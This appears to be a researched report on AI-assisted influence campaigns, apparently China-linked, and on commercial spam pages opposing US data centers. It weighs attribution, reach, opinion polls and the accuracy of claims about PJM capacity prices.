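The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 404 Media was looking for posts worth writing about and did not count how many got no response. Some of the likes could also be fake. Some pages, such as the football one, could reach people who had followed them for other reasons, an advantage the short-lived accounts on X did not have. Still, the likes suggest crude AI pictures attacking data centers could find an audience in 2026, so the cartoons were probably not the main reason the China-linked posts failed.

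### Why spam looks like a foreign campaign

"Life in Oklahoma" has an anonymous owner, a misleading local name, an administrator in Bangladesh and AI images similar to those on other pages. A covert influence operation could look the same. Commercial operators and covert influence operators both pretend to be local and look for something that people are already angry about, but they post for different reasons. Meta could look at who receives the advertising income, but outsiders usually have to guess the motive.

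Alethea, which monitored state media and social platforms from January to June 2026, suspected a campaign. Its report, *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), describes a "three-layer structure" of open state media, covert operations and AI-generated content. The company accepts that the opposition is real and that foreign governments did not create it. It counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, or about four a day. That is not many for three countries' outlets on such a prominent subject, and Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, notes that only some of the mentions were aimed at American audiences. The covert layer consists of two Russian operations, one of which targeted a data center in Armenia.

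Alethea puts the Bangladesh-run pages in the third layer. *How State Actors and AI Slop Are Amplifying Data Center Revolt*, a longer version of the same research, calls the mismatch between the pages' names and locations a "common laundering tactic" for faking grassroots agreement. But a spammer would hide the location too, since few people in Oklahoma would follow a page about their state openly run from Bangladesh. Alethea describes no contact between the pages and any government. It also puts the China-linked comic strip made with ChatGPT in this layer, which groups a covert operation with what may be ordinary spam.

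In its advice to companies, Alethea distinguishes "financially motivated slop" from "geopolitically motivated state media", a distinction the three-layer picture loses. It also warns companies that bot activity does not cancel out real concern. Alethea sells detection of inauthentic accounts to businesses whose projects might face such opposition, so it has a reason to make the threat look connected.

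Some pro-AI industry groups went further, blaming China, its proxies and other countries in its sphere of influence for a barrage of messages they believed were bot-driven. Axios reported their claims in *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's report. Attribution that broad could count a lot of foreign spam as Chinese propaganda.

Even specialists find some cases hard to attribute. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes more than 300 accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites that used AI-generated commentators or deepfakes of real people such as Rachel Maddow. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the channels belonged to one network. Recurring anti-Western and pro-China commentary might suggest a Chinese operation, but much of the content was factual,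 and Sadek and Turner thought that some channels might exist to make money. One invented commentator, who appeared on 154 channels, was known for low-effort videos about gold, silver and investment. These channels may be the avatar network in Sadek's June statement, since she and Turner found many of the accounts in May and June. If so, both of her exceptions could turn out to be largely commercial.

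A commercial page can also become a propaganda account. Coolture, one of the X accounts in Graphika's October findings, had been a Philippine culture blog with more than 200,000 followers. It was dormant from 2022 to 2024, then began posting pro-China material and divisive content about the US. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked it or bought it. The owner of "Life in Texas" could presumably sell that page with its followers too, so evidence that a page began as spam doesn't show who controls it later.

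### Pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* studied pro-China and pro-Russia accounts in general rather than starting from the data center debate. The company, an American national security contractor, used human experts and machine learning models to find inauthentic accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. To qualify, an account had to share pro-China or pro-Russia content, claim no official connection to either government, and either post automatically or misrepresent who ran it.

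The models' precision, the share of flagged accounts that are inauthentic, averaged 86%. Their recall, the share of inauthentic accounts that they flag, averaged 83%. At those rates, if the models flagged 10,000 accounts, they would be wrong about 1,400 of them and would miss roughly 1,800 inauthentic accounts. That is accurate enough to describe trends, but it would be a poor basis for accusing any particular account.

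Two Six found between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts in each of the pro-China and pro-Russia groups, and neither group grew much over the three years. Their post volume fell by half. The share of original posts with images doubled for pro-China accounts and more than quadrupled for pro-Russia ones. The pro-China accounts used more English and less Chinese, and both groups posted more slowly, which made them look less like bots. Two Six concluded that operators were probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them. The counts of posts and images are reliable enough, but Two Six inferred the role of AI, and operators may also have slowed down because X had become better at catching accounts that posted quickly.

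The changes brought the accounts little attention. The typical account received one like, reply or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year about 15 pro-Russia accounts did better, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post, but Two Six reports no such group among the pro-China accounts. AI was a prominent subject for the pro-China accounts, which often claimed from 2025 onward that China was ahead of the US. The published summary doesn't mention data centers.

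Two Six would probably have missed the data center accounts. It excluded "burner accounts" meant to spread a single narrative, and accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning China or Russia. Either rule could exclude the accounts Linvill found. These exclusions were sensible, since Two Six wanted to follow persistent accounts over time. But the drop in its post counts doesn't show that China-based operators were posting less overall, because they could have moved some of their work to disposable accounts or other platforms, which the study didn't cover.

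### Faster, but not much better

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, from November 2025, examined nine ongoing influence operations, including ones it tied to China and Russia, and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI for images, video, text or translation. AI had made their work faster but not better, and most of the output was low-quality "slop." Sadek said in *Some of the largest online propaganda campaigns are using 'AI slop'* that the vast majority of the operations' posts on Western platforms got little or no attention, as they had before AI.

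Two Six's title suggests the opposite of what Graphika found, but the two studies mostly measured different things. Graphika judged the quality of what nine known operations produced. Two Six counted images, languages and posting speeds across thousands of accounts. An account can double the share of its posts that include pictures even if the pictures are poor. Graphika's approach would miss operations that nobody has identified yet, which may well be more skillful.

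AI does help with some tasks. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise and Doubt* describes Spamouflage-linked accounts spreading a probably AI-generated poster about the Tibetan exile elections, along with texts attacking several candidates. The need to find illustrations and a fluent translator would once have made it harder to target such a small audience.

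## How many people the campaigns reached, and whether they changed opinion

The Facebook spam pages seem to have found an audience. It is harder to say whether the China-linked posts did, partly because people use "reach" for several different things: output (how much an operation posts), views (how many times those posts appear on someone's screen), engagement (likes, replies and reposts), and changes in what people believe or do. Engagement matters only if it comes from real users. Posting a lot doesn't guarantee any views, and even widely viewed posts may not change anyone's opinion.

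Outsiders have partial figures for the data center campaign's output, such as the 90 posts that Linvill recovered. X must know how many views the posts got but has not published the number. The largest known audience for the cartoons saw them in X's own announcement, where X said it suspected the accounts were Chinese.

OpenAI wrote that most of the posts it identified had "little or no observable engagement", but it gave no figures. It also found no sign that real accounts with large followings had spread the false claims about ChatGPT data. OpenAI did not claim that the campaigns had changed people's beliefs, and nobody has tried to measure whether they did.

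### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the activity on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined the company. He published a revised version in his chapter of a guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). The scale rates an operation by how many platforms carry its content and how many communities see it. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from the same source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper.

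| Category | How far the content spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost each other and that nobody else reposts |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
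| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, unveiling leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
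| Six | It affects policy, diplomacy or events, or poses a credible risk of doing so | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by a pro-Indian operation |

The scale counts the communities a campaign reaches rather than the number of people. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts don't spread beyond those followers, because they already agree with it. Nimmo describes the scale as a measure of potential impact. He designed it to help investigators compare operations while their evidence is still incomplete, and he says that measuring the actual effect on a society would take much larger datasets.

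OpenAI gave a Category One rating, for "activity spanning one platform, with no evidence of breakout", but it may have rated only one of the two clusters. The rating appears at the end of the tariff case study, followed by remarks about the false ChatGPT data claims and "this operation targeting OpenAI". The data center case study has no impact section. Elsewhere OpenAI says neither campaign appeared to gain much authentic engagement, so it clearly thought both had failed.

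That reading would also resolve an apparent contradiction between the rating, which is for activity on one platform, and OpenAI's statement that the data center team's content appeared on "multiple social media platforms". Category One fits the tariff cluster well, since all the tariff posts OpenAI describes were on X. If the rating was meant to cover the data center cluster too, it looks slightly too low. Nimmo said in June that those operators were on X and Facebook, and he defines Category Two to include operations that post on several platforms without breaking out. His chapter gives almost exactly this case, a Spamouflage video that appeared on YouTube, on Twitter and on a Facebook page with no followers. The correction would make little practical difference, since the content did not find a new audience in either case.

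Nimmo devised the scale and is now the principal investigator on the team that applied it, so no outsider has graded these campaigns. This would be a bigger concern if the rating were high, because OpenAI would benefit if Americans saw opposition to data centers as foreign. The lowest rating on the scale doesn't support that view, but it does suggest that OpenAI caught the operation before it could do any harm, which would also benefit the company. Linvill's search gives some independent support for a low rating, at least for the posts on X.

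An operation's low rating can change suddenly. Spamouflage usually rated Category Two, but Venezuela's foreign minister once reposted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers, which Nimmo counts as a Category Five moment. The video, which asked what had happened to the United States during the pandemic, was not obviously better than the others, so an operation that posts constantly can fail for years and then get lucky. No similar moment is known for the data center cartoons, and accounts that X suspends after two or three posts have few chances of one.

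The Breakout Scale is also a poor fit for operations that do not need a big audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a firm used its model Claude to run fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic said such cases called for new ways to evaluate operations that work by building relationships and joining communities. Parts of the data center team's work were of this kind. Its Facebook plan relied on believable personas interacting over time, and its messages to a YouTuber needed to persuade only one or two people. There is no evidence that either worked, but if one had, the scale might not have registered it at first.

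### What likes can show

Outsiders use engagement as evidence mainly because they can see it. Nimmo discussed the problems with engagement in *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, a University of Michigan lesson recorded when he worked at Graphika. He preferred to ask where a story is spreading and who is picking it up.

Engagement counts can be too high because accounts in a network often react to one another. DiResta notes that some accounts may create posts while others inauthentically amplify them, so like counts "don't tell the whole story". In an example from Nimmo's chapter, a group of Twitter accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures posted a Spamouflage video and reposted one another, but no other accounts joined in. The repost count alone would have wrongly suggested that the video had some support.

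Likes from a network's own accounts can inflate engagement counts, but at least 59 of the accounts Linvill found had no engagement at all, even from their own network. For these accounts, undercounting is the more relevant error, since engagement counts leave out people who read posts without reacting and audiences on other platforms.

X suspended the accounts so early that the posts may have failed because of its spam controls, not because Americans disliked the cartoons. The same cartoons might have done better on accounts that stayed up. The cause makes little difference to the posts' actual reach in 2026, because posts that X removed within days could not keep gaining readers.

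The six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms provide a baseline. 84% of their roughly 700,000 tweets had no likes, but the most successful had 31,303 engagements, according to the Election Integrity Partnership's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, the original analysis by DiResta's group and its partners. DiResta adds that one of the Iranian networks got some pickup. Even so, the analysts found that real Americans dominated the conversations the networks tried to enter.

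If the data center accounts had done as well as those networks, about nine of every 59 posts would have had at least one like. Linvill's 59 accounts had none between them, so they did worse than an already poor average. The comparison is not fair, since his archive contains only suspended accounts and he searched for a single hashtag. The 2022 figures also show that averages can mislead, because one tweet in a set of 700,000 can get more attention than thousands of others combined. A sample of 90 posts could easily miss such a tweet.

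### Whether such posts persuade the people who see them

The closest real-world study concerns Russian accounts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,500 Americans more than once during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the tweets they could have seen. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw the most. The study found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and later changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

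That result covers one platform and one election, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. It is still useful here because the Russian accounts had real audiences, which the data center accounts apparently lacked. It also shows how posts can spread without changing opinion, since the people who like and share them may already agree.

Propaganda can have much larger effects in experiments. For *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write articles making the same claims as articles from real covert campaigns, then tested both sets on more than 8,000 Americans. About 24% of the people who had read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so bad writing is probably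 no longer much of an obstacle to persuasion.

These findings are compatible because people in an experiment have already agreed to take part. Goldstein and colleagues gave their participants a whole article and questioned them straight afterwards. An operator on X has to get a stranger to stop scrolling and look at a post from an account with no followers, and the effect then has to last. A campaign's total effect depends on how many people see it and how much it changes each person's opinion, so making a post more persuasive achieves nothing if nobody sees it.

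The same caution applies to survey questions. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reported that views in a POLITICO poll shifted noticeably when the question associated data centers with Donald Trump. Many respondents said they knew little about the facilities, so a message that reached them might well have influenced them. But the pollster put the association in front of every respondent who got that version of the question, while operators on X could not ensure that people saw their posts.

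The data center posts also had limited room to change minds, because many Americans already believed their main claim. In a November 2025 survey described in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), about two-thirds of people said a data center would raise local electricity prices. In a Pew Research Center poll of Americans on 20–26 January 2026, the same month as the recovered posts, 38% said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% said mostly good.

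### What the polls measured

People on both sides of the dispute cite a University of Pennsylvania survey that found growing opposition to local data centers. The full results are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center asked US adults whether they favored or opposed new data centers in their area. Opposition rose 12 points, from 49% in the first round (17 February to 20 March) to 61% in the second (16 June to 19 July). Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%.

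The survey is unusually good evidence of a real change because 1,241 people answered both rounds. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among them (95% confidence interval: 9 to 16 points), an increase that can't come from having interviewed different people. Opinion about AI in general hardly changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was statistically unchanged, at 39%.

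Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed, compared with 49% in Annenberg's first round. News stories have dated the Gallup poll to May, when it was released, but Gallup conducted it on 2–18 March, during Annenberg's first round, so a change in opinion can't explain the gap. The main reason is probably the choice of answers. In Annenberg's survey, 30% of people said they neither supported nor opposed local construction. Of the rest, 70% were opposed, almost the same as in Gallup's poll, where hardly anybody was in the middle. Gallup also specified that the data centers were for AI. It had never asked the question before, so its poll can't show a trend.

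Describing a data center's purpose affects support for it in some polls but makes little difference in others. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, based on an August survey for a technology policy think tank, found majority support for data centers used for online banking or video streaming, and less support for those used to train AI models. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tested questions with and without a mention of AI and found only a small difference. Following one pollster's question over time is therefore safer than comparing figures from different pollsters.

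Three pollsters asked about data centers before and after the January posts. Change Research asked registered voters about construction in their local area. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, used the same wording in four rounds to ask registered voters about a data center near where they live. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports all four rounds. YouGov (2025) asked adults whether building new data centers had a positive or negative effect on the country, and YouGov (2026) repeated the question in May.

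| Pollster | Opposed, or negative, before the January posts | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap | 42% (August 2025) | 51% (February 2026), about 70% (May), 75% (August) |
| YouGov | 32% (December 2025) | 47% (May 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Not asked | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July) |
| Gallup | Not asked | 71% (March 2026) |

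The YouGov figures are based on the assumption that its published percentages run from very positive to very negative. A similar poll covered in The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) lists its answers in that order, and the two polls' results match closely when read that way. The Heatmap and Change Research polls are not fully independent, because Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap's poll, is part of Change Research.

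### Comparing the polls with the dates of the posts

Change Research's figures are the most useful for timing. Local opposition to data centers doubled between March and December 2025, accounting for 26 of the 39 points it gained by April 2026. The earliest data center post anyone has recovered is from January 2026, so the recovered posts can't have caused that increase, and something else was capable of turning many Americans against data centers.

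The other polls fit this less well. Heatmap's biggest jump came between February and May 2026, and YouGov's negative answers rose by 15 points between December and May. These dates do not rule out the possibility that the January posts started the shift. Annenberg's increase shows that opinion was still changing months after the posts, but it supports neither side because the poll has no reading from before them.

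Opposition also remained high long after X had suspended the accounts. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported in October that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* followed on 23 November, after the midterms. A few days of posts could explain this only if their effect lasted a very long time, though the operators might have made other posts that nobody has found.

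Timing is weak evidence about causes because, during the same months, companies announced new projects, residents got their electricity bills and politicians took sides. A national poll reflects the combined effect of all of these. To isolate the effect of the posts, a researcher would have to compare people who saw them with similar people who did not, as Eady and colleagues did for the Russian accounts.

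If each of X's 200 accounts posted three times, they made about 600 posts. The 12-point increase that Annenberg found is equivalent to roughly 30 million adults. To cause it, each post would have had to turn about 50,000 people against data centers, with no overlap between posts. The least successful of the Russian tweets that Nimmo described in June had 57 views. At that rate, 600 posts would have had about 34,000 views in total. Even if each view had come from a different American adult, the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed twice would probably have included none of those viewers.

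The estimate leaves out any views on Facebook, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly 1,000 for the posts to explain the rise, even if they persuaded everyone who saw them.

These polls could not detect a campaign that changed the minds of only a few thousand people, since even Annenberg's has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. A few thousand people could matter if they all lived in a county that was about to vote on a project, but OpenAI describes no posts aimed at a particular site, and the recovered posts were about capacity auctions covering a whole region. X could replace most of this guesswork by publishing the view counts for the 200 accounts.

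## Were the claims about electricity prices true?

The campaign's claims about electricity prices were largely accurate for PJM's region, although the cartoons went beyond the evidence. Most of the claims concern PJM's capacity auctions, and PJM publishes enough data to test them. Neither OpenAI nor X called the claims untrue, and OpenAI described worries about energy prices as existing public concerns.

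### How PJM sets the price

PJM starts by forecasting the highest demand in a delivery year, which runs from June to May. It then adds enough reserve that it should expect to run short on only one day in ten years. PJM normally holds the auction more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the 2027/2028 auction only about 18 months before. The forecast peak for 2027/2028 is about 164,600 megawatts (MW), 5,250 MW more than for the year before.

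Power plant owners then offer capacity at a price, and so do businesses that promise to cut their electricity use when PJM asks. PJM credits each plant only with the output it expects when supply is tightest, so a solar farm counts for far less than its full output. This is why the 2027/2028 target of 152,400 MW was lower than the forecast peak, even though it included a 20% reserve.

PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until supply meets its demand curve, which sets how much more it will pay per megawatt when capacity is scarce. All accepted sellers in an area get the same clearing price, in dollars per megawatt per day, even if they would have taken less. A little extra demand can therefore raise the cost of all the capacity PJM buys.

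After prices jumped, PJM agreed with Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro to limit them. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM coordinated with its states' governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, to set a price cap and floor for four auctions.

The auction for 2027/2028, held in December 2025, cleared at the cap of $333.44. PJM accepted nearly every offer but still fell 6,623 MW short of its reliability target, according to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). (The shortfall is 6,517 MW after accounting for customers who have agreed to use less when prices rise.) PJM estimates that the price would have been $529.80 without the cap, if sellers had made the same offers.

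The next auction, in July 2026, had a similar result. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a price of $325, again the cap, and a shortfall of 6,831 MW. Without the cap, the price would have been an estimated $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 in the ComEd zone in northern Illinois.

### From the auction to a household bill

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI infrastructure, explains that capacity is one part of a household electricity bill, alongside energy, transmission and local distribution. Utilities pay PJM for capacity, and they and state commissions decide how and when that cost reaches households.

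Suppose a household accounts for 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) of peak demand. At the 2027/2028 price, its capacity costs 0.003 × $333.44 × 365, or about $365 a year. At the 2024/2025 price of $28.92, the same capacity would have cost about $32. These figures leave out reserve and other adjustments. PJM's adjustment for 2027/2028 multiplies peak demand by 0.926, which lowers the $365 to about $338.

The rise looks especially steep because the starting price, $28.92, was the lowest in any auction PJM lists. The average for the eight delivery years up to 2024/2025 was about $89, at which the household would pay $98. The price rose more than elevenfold from the low but less than fourfold from that average. PJM also changed how it counts plants' capacity in 2025/2026, so earlier and later prices are not strictly comparable.

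The table combines PJM's results with estimates of how much data centers added to the charges, discussed below.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Cost of 3 kilowatts for a year | Total charges | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $32 | $2.2 billion | Not estimated |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $296 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $360 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
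| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $365 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $356 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The total charges are not quite what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

Customers also don't pay an auction price until its delivery year begins. In January 2026, the accounts that Linvill found were posting about an auction whose price will not take effect until June 2027 and was only 1.3% higher than the previous one. The big jump had taken effect in June 2025, so if a family's capacity charge was higher that winter, the increase came from an earlier auction.

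### How much of the cost comes from data centers

The main estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, which calculates what the auction would have cost without data centers in the demand forecast and attributes the difference to them. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported the monitor's estimate for the 2027/2028 auction as $6.5 billion, or 40% of the total. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion to data centers for the July auction and $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46.2% of all charges. S&P Global (2026) cites an estimate of $9.33 billion for 2025/2026, which leaves about $7.3 billion for 2026/2027.

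Data centers made up only about 10% of the forecast peak for 2027/2028, but they account for 40% of the charges because their demand raises the price of everyone's capacity. Their forecast load rose by 5,078 MW from the previous auction, about 97% of the total increase.

The data center part of the charges fell over the four auctions, even though the data center load in the forecast rose from about 7,900 MW to 21,500 MW. The price cap is the likely reason, since extra demand cannot push the price above it. Without the cap, the 2027/2028 auction would have cost $26.3 billion, and by the monitor's method data centers would have been responsible for roughly 62% of that.

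About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion relates to data centers that did not yet exist. Customers will have to pay for that capacity even if nobody builds the data centers, so RTO Insider warned that everybody else could end up "paying for a mirage". The forecasts look unreliable. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that utilities had lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large users. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought that PJM's planned emergency purchase might shrink from 6,800 MW to 630 MW.

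Joe Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, said data centers were not "actually paying" the costs described in Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*. This is a little too strong, because a working data center is also a customer and pays for its own capacity. If all the forecast data centers open by 2027/2028 and pay in proportion to their share of the peak, they will cover about $1.7 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would then pay about $4.8 billion more than they would without the data centers, rather than $6.5 billion more. If the new data centers don't open, other customers will pay nearly everything.

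For the household above, 40% of $365 is $146 a year. This is an upper estimate, because part of the monitor's $6.5 billion comes from buying more capacity rather than from a higher price. The monitor's figures for costs already incurred give a similar result. In the first half of 2026, data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to wholesale power costs through the capacity market, or about $111 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The extra cost is probably about $9 to $12 a month, which is noticeable but much less than a whole electricity bill.

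### What else raised the cost of power

The same $11.11 was only 9.7% of the total wholesale cost in PJM, which rose by half in a year, from $76.16 to $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Energy, as opposed to capacity, accounted for about $23 of the $38 increase. The monitor also says that data centers did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs.

Much of the rise in energy costs came in a short winter spike. The energy price averaged $155 per megawatt-hour in January 2026 and was back to about $40 by March. Data centers run all year, so they can't be the only cause of the spike. Cold weather and fuel prices are more likely causes. In the month when the accounts were posting about capacity auctions, capacity made up 8% of PJM's wholesale costs and energy 81%.

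The E&E News headline *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*, about the first quarter of 2026, therefore overstates data centers' role. But the monitor's 9.7% figure is probably too low, because it covers only the capacity market. Bowring told Utility Dive that data centers had also raised energy and transmission costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted $4.4 billion in data center-related transmission projects that PJM customers will pay for, according to Utility Dive. Household bills also include local distribution, so repairing lines after storms can raise them without affecting wholesale prices.

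Supply has been slow to respond to the higher prices. In July 2025, PJM (2025) said that more than 46,000 MW of approved projects remained unbuilt, and blamed permitting, supply chains and changing costs. The July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new or upgraded generation, and coal offers fell by about 3,500 MW, mainly because owners planned to close plants. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) adds that worldwide demand for equipment has made new gas plants much more expensive.

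Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM itself. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimated that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells data about the grid and data center power, but that is no reason to dismiss the calculation. They and Monitoring Analytics could both be right. Overestimating how much capacity is needed costs far more when supply is tight than when plants are plentiful, and data centers helped make supply tight. Monitoring Analytics thinks supply would eventually have tightened without data centers, but slowly enough for developers to respond.

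### Whether data centers can make power cheaper

Growing demand can also lower average rates. Much of the cost of power lines stays the same however much electricity they carry, so a large new customer that pays its share leaves less for everyone else to cover. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) reviews the research on this subject. The work was supported by Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds data centers.

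PJM's transmission costs suggest how much customers might save when the cost of the lines is spread over more electricity. Transmission cost $19.88 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, when the region used 2.5% more electricity than a year earlier. If usage had not grown and the lines had cost the same, transmission would have cost about $20.38 per megawatt-hour. Growth therefore saved customers at most 50 cents per megawatt-hour, compared with the $11.11 that data centers added through capacity costs. The saving from data centers alone was smaller, because they caused only some of the growth and utilities built some of the lines for them.

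In a region with spare power plants and underused lines, a data center might lower its neighbors' bills, but PJM is short of capacity, so each new data center there makes an expensive shortage worse.

### Attempts to make data centers pay

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring said that PJM's rules made this impossible. He wanted data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts, so that other customers would no longer pay for capacity that data centers had requested but never used.

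PJM planned a one-time "backstop" purchase to fill the shortfall instead. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM told FERC the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. FERC approved only part of the plan in September over concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026) covers the dispute.

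The regular auction planned for December 2026 still included data centers in its forecast. State consumer advocates and the market monitor said that going ahead with it could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

### The campaign's claims, one by one

The claims below come from the operators' requests to ChatGPT, as OpenAI summarized them, and from the posts X described.

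| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity prices are rising | Supported | The price rose from $28.92 to $333.44 over three auctions, though the last step was small |
| Higher peak demand is raising them | Supported | PJM's forecast grew, but slow construction and plant closures also contributed |
| The new demand comes from data centers and AI | Supported for data centers, exaggerated for AI | Data centers made up about 97% of one year's forecast growth, but the monitor doesn't count AI separately |
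| Data centers are straining the grid | Supported in PJM | PJM missed its reliability target in two consecutive auctions |
| Ordinary households end up paying | Depends on the region | PJM customers pay more, but the amount varies by utility and state |
| Data centers "get subsidized while we foot the bill" | Exaggerated | Other customers pay more because of data centers, which also pay for their own capacity |
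| Data center operators get rich at the public's expense | Exaggerated | Capacity payments go to the owners of power plants |

It is easy to read too much into the claim about strain. PJM says that missing its reserve target means it will have smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily that it will be unable to meet demand. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the first shortfall to both a surge in data center load and supply chain problems.

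The accuracy of the claim about households depends heavily on the region. Most of Texas has no capacity charge, so an argument based on capacity auctions doesn't apply there, though data centers may still affect energy prices. Even within PJM, some utilities arrange capacity for their own customers outside the auction. The posts linked to news about particular auctions, which gave careful readers the context, but the slogans on the cartoons didn't mention a region.

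"Subsidized" is the most debatable word. The monitor says that data centers "impose capacity costs on other customers", which is close to the slogan's claim. But residents don't pay for the data centers' electricity, and a reader could easily take the slogan to mean that they do.

The drawings of executives and robots with sacks of money are the least accurate part. Data center companies may benefit when other customers share the cost of serving them, but they don't receive the $16.4 billion. The higher capacity payments go to the owners of existing power plants.

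### How accurate claims can still deceive

The posts misled people about who was speaking. The phrase "while we foot the bill" implied that the people behind the accounts paid PJM's prices, but they were probably in China and did not.

Readers could open the linked article to check that an auction had cleared at $333.44, but they had to trust the account to take its post as a sign that an ordinary American was angry about the price. If one team ran dozens of such accounts, the posts are evidence of only that team's work, even if every price they quoted was correct.

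People who hide their identity can also mislead by choosing which facts to mention. OpenAI's summary of the operators' requests mentions neither power plant closures nor slow construction of new ones. A resident fighting a local project might leave out the same facts, but readers who know that the resident opposes the project can allow for that. Readers of these posts did not know whose interests the selection served.

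Exposing the accounts does not disprove the price figures. PJM's market monitor published its 40% estimate in January 2026, the same month as the recovered posts, and customers will pay the auction price regardless of the posts.

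## Claims that China drives the opposition, and the response in Washington and the industry

In 2026 a number of investors and Republican politicians blamed China for the opposition to data centers, though PJM's customers had their own reasons to dislike them. Their claim goes well beyond the fake accounts that OpenAI and X found. They say foreign money and propaganda, much of it Chinese, are behind the campaigns of real American groups. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an industry event that the resistance was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to Michigan Public.

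Much of the evidence comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published on 18 May. The institute is a nonprofit that mainly advocates for cryptocurrency. Sam Lyman, its head of research, wrote the report and published a second part on 29 June. He had been chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, before that, public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company.

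### The funding argument

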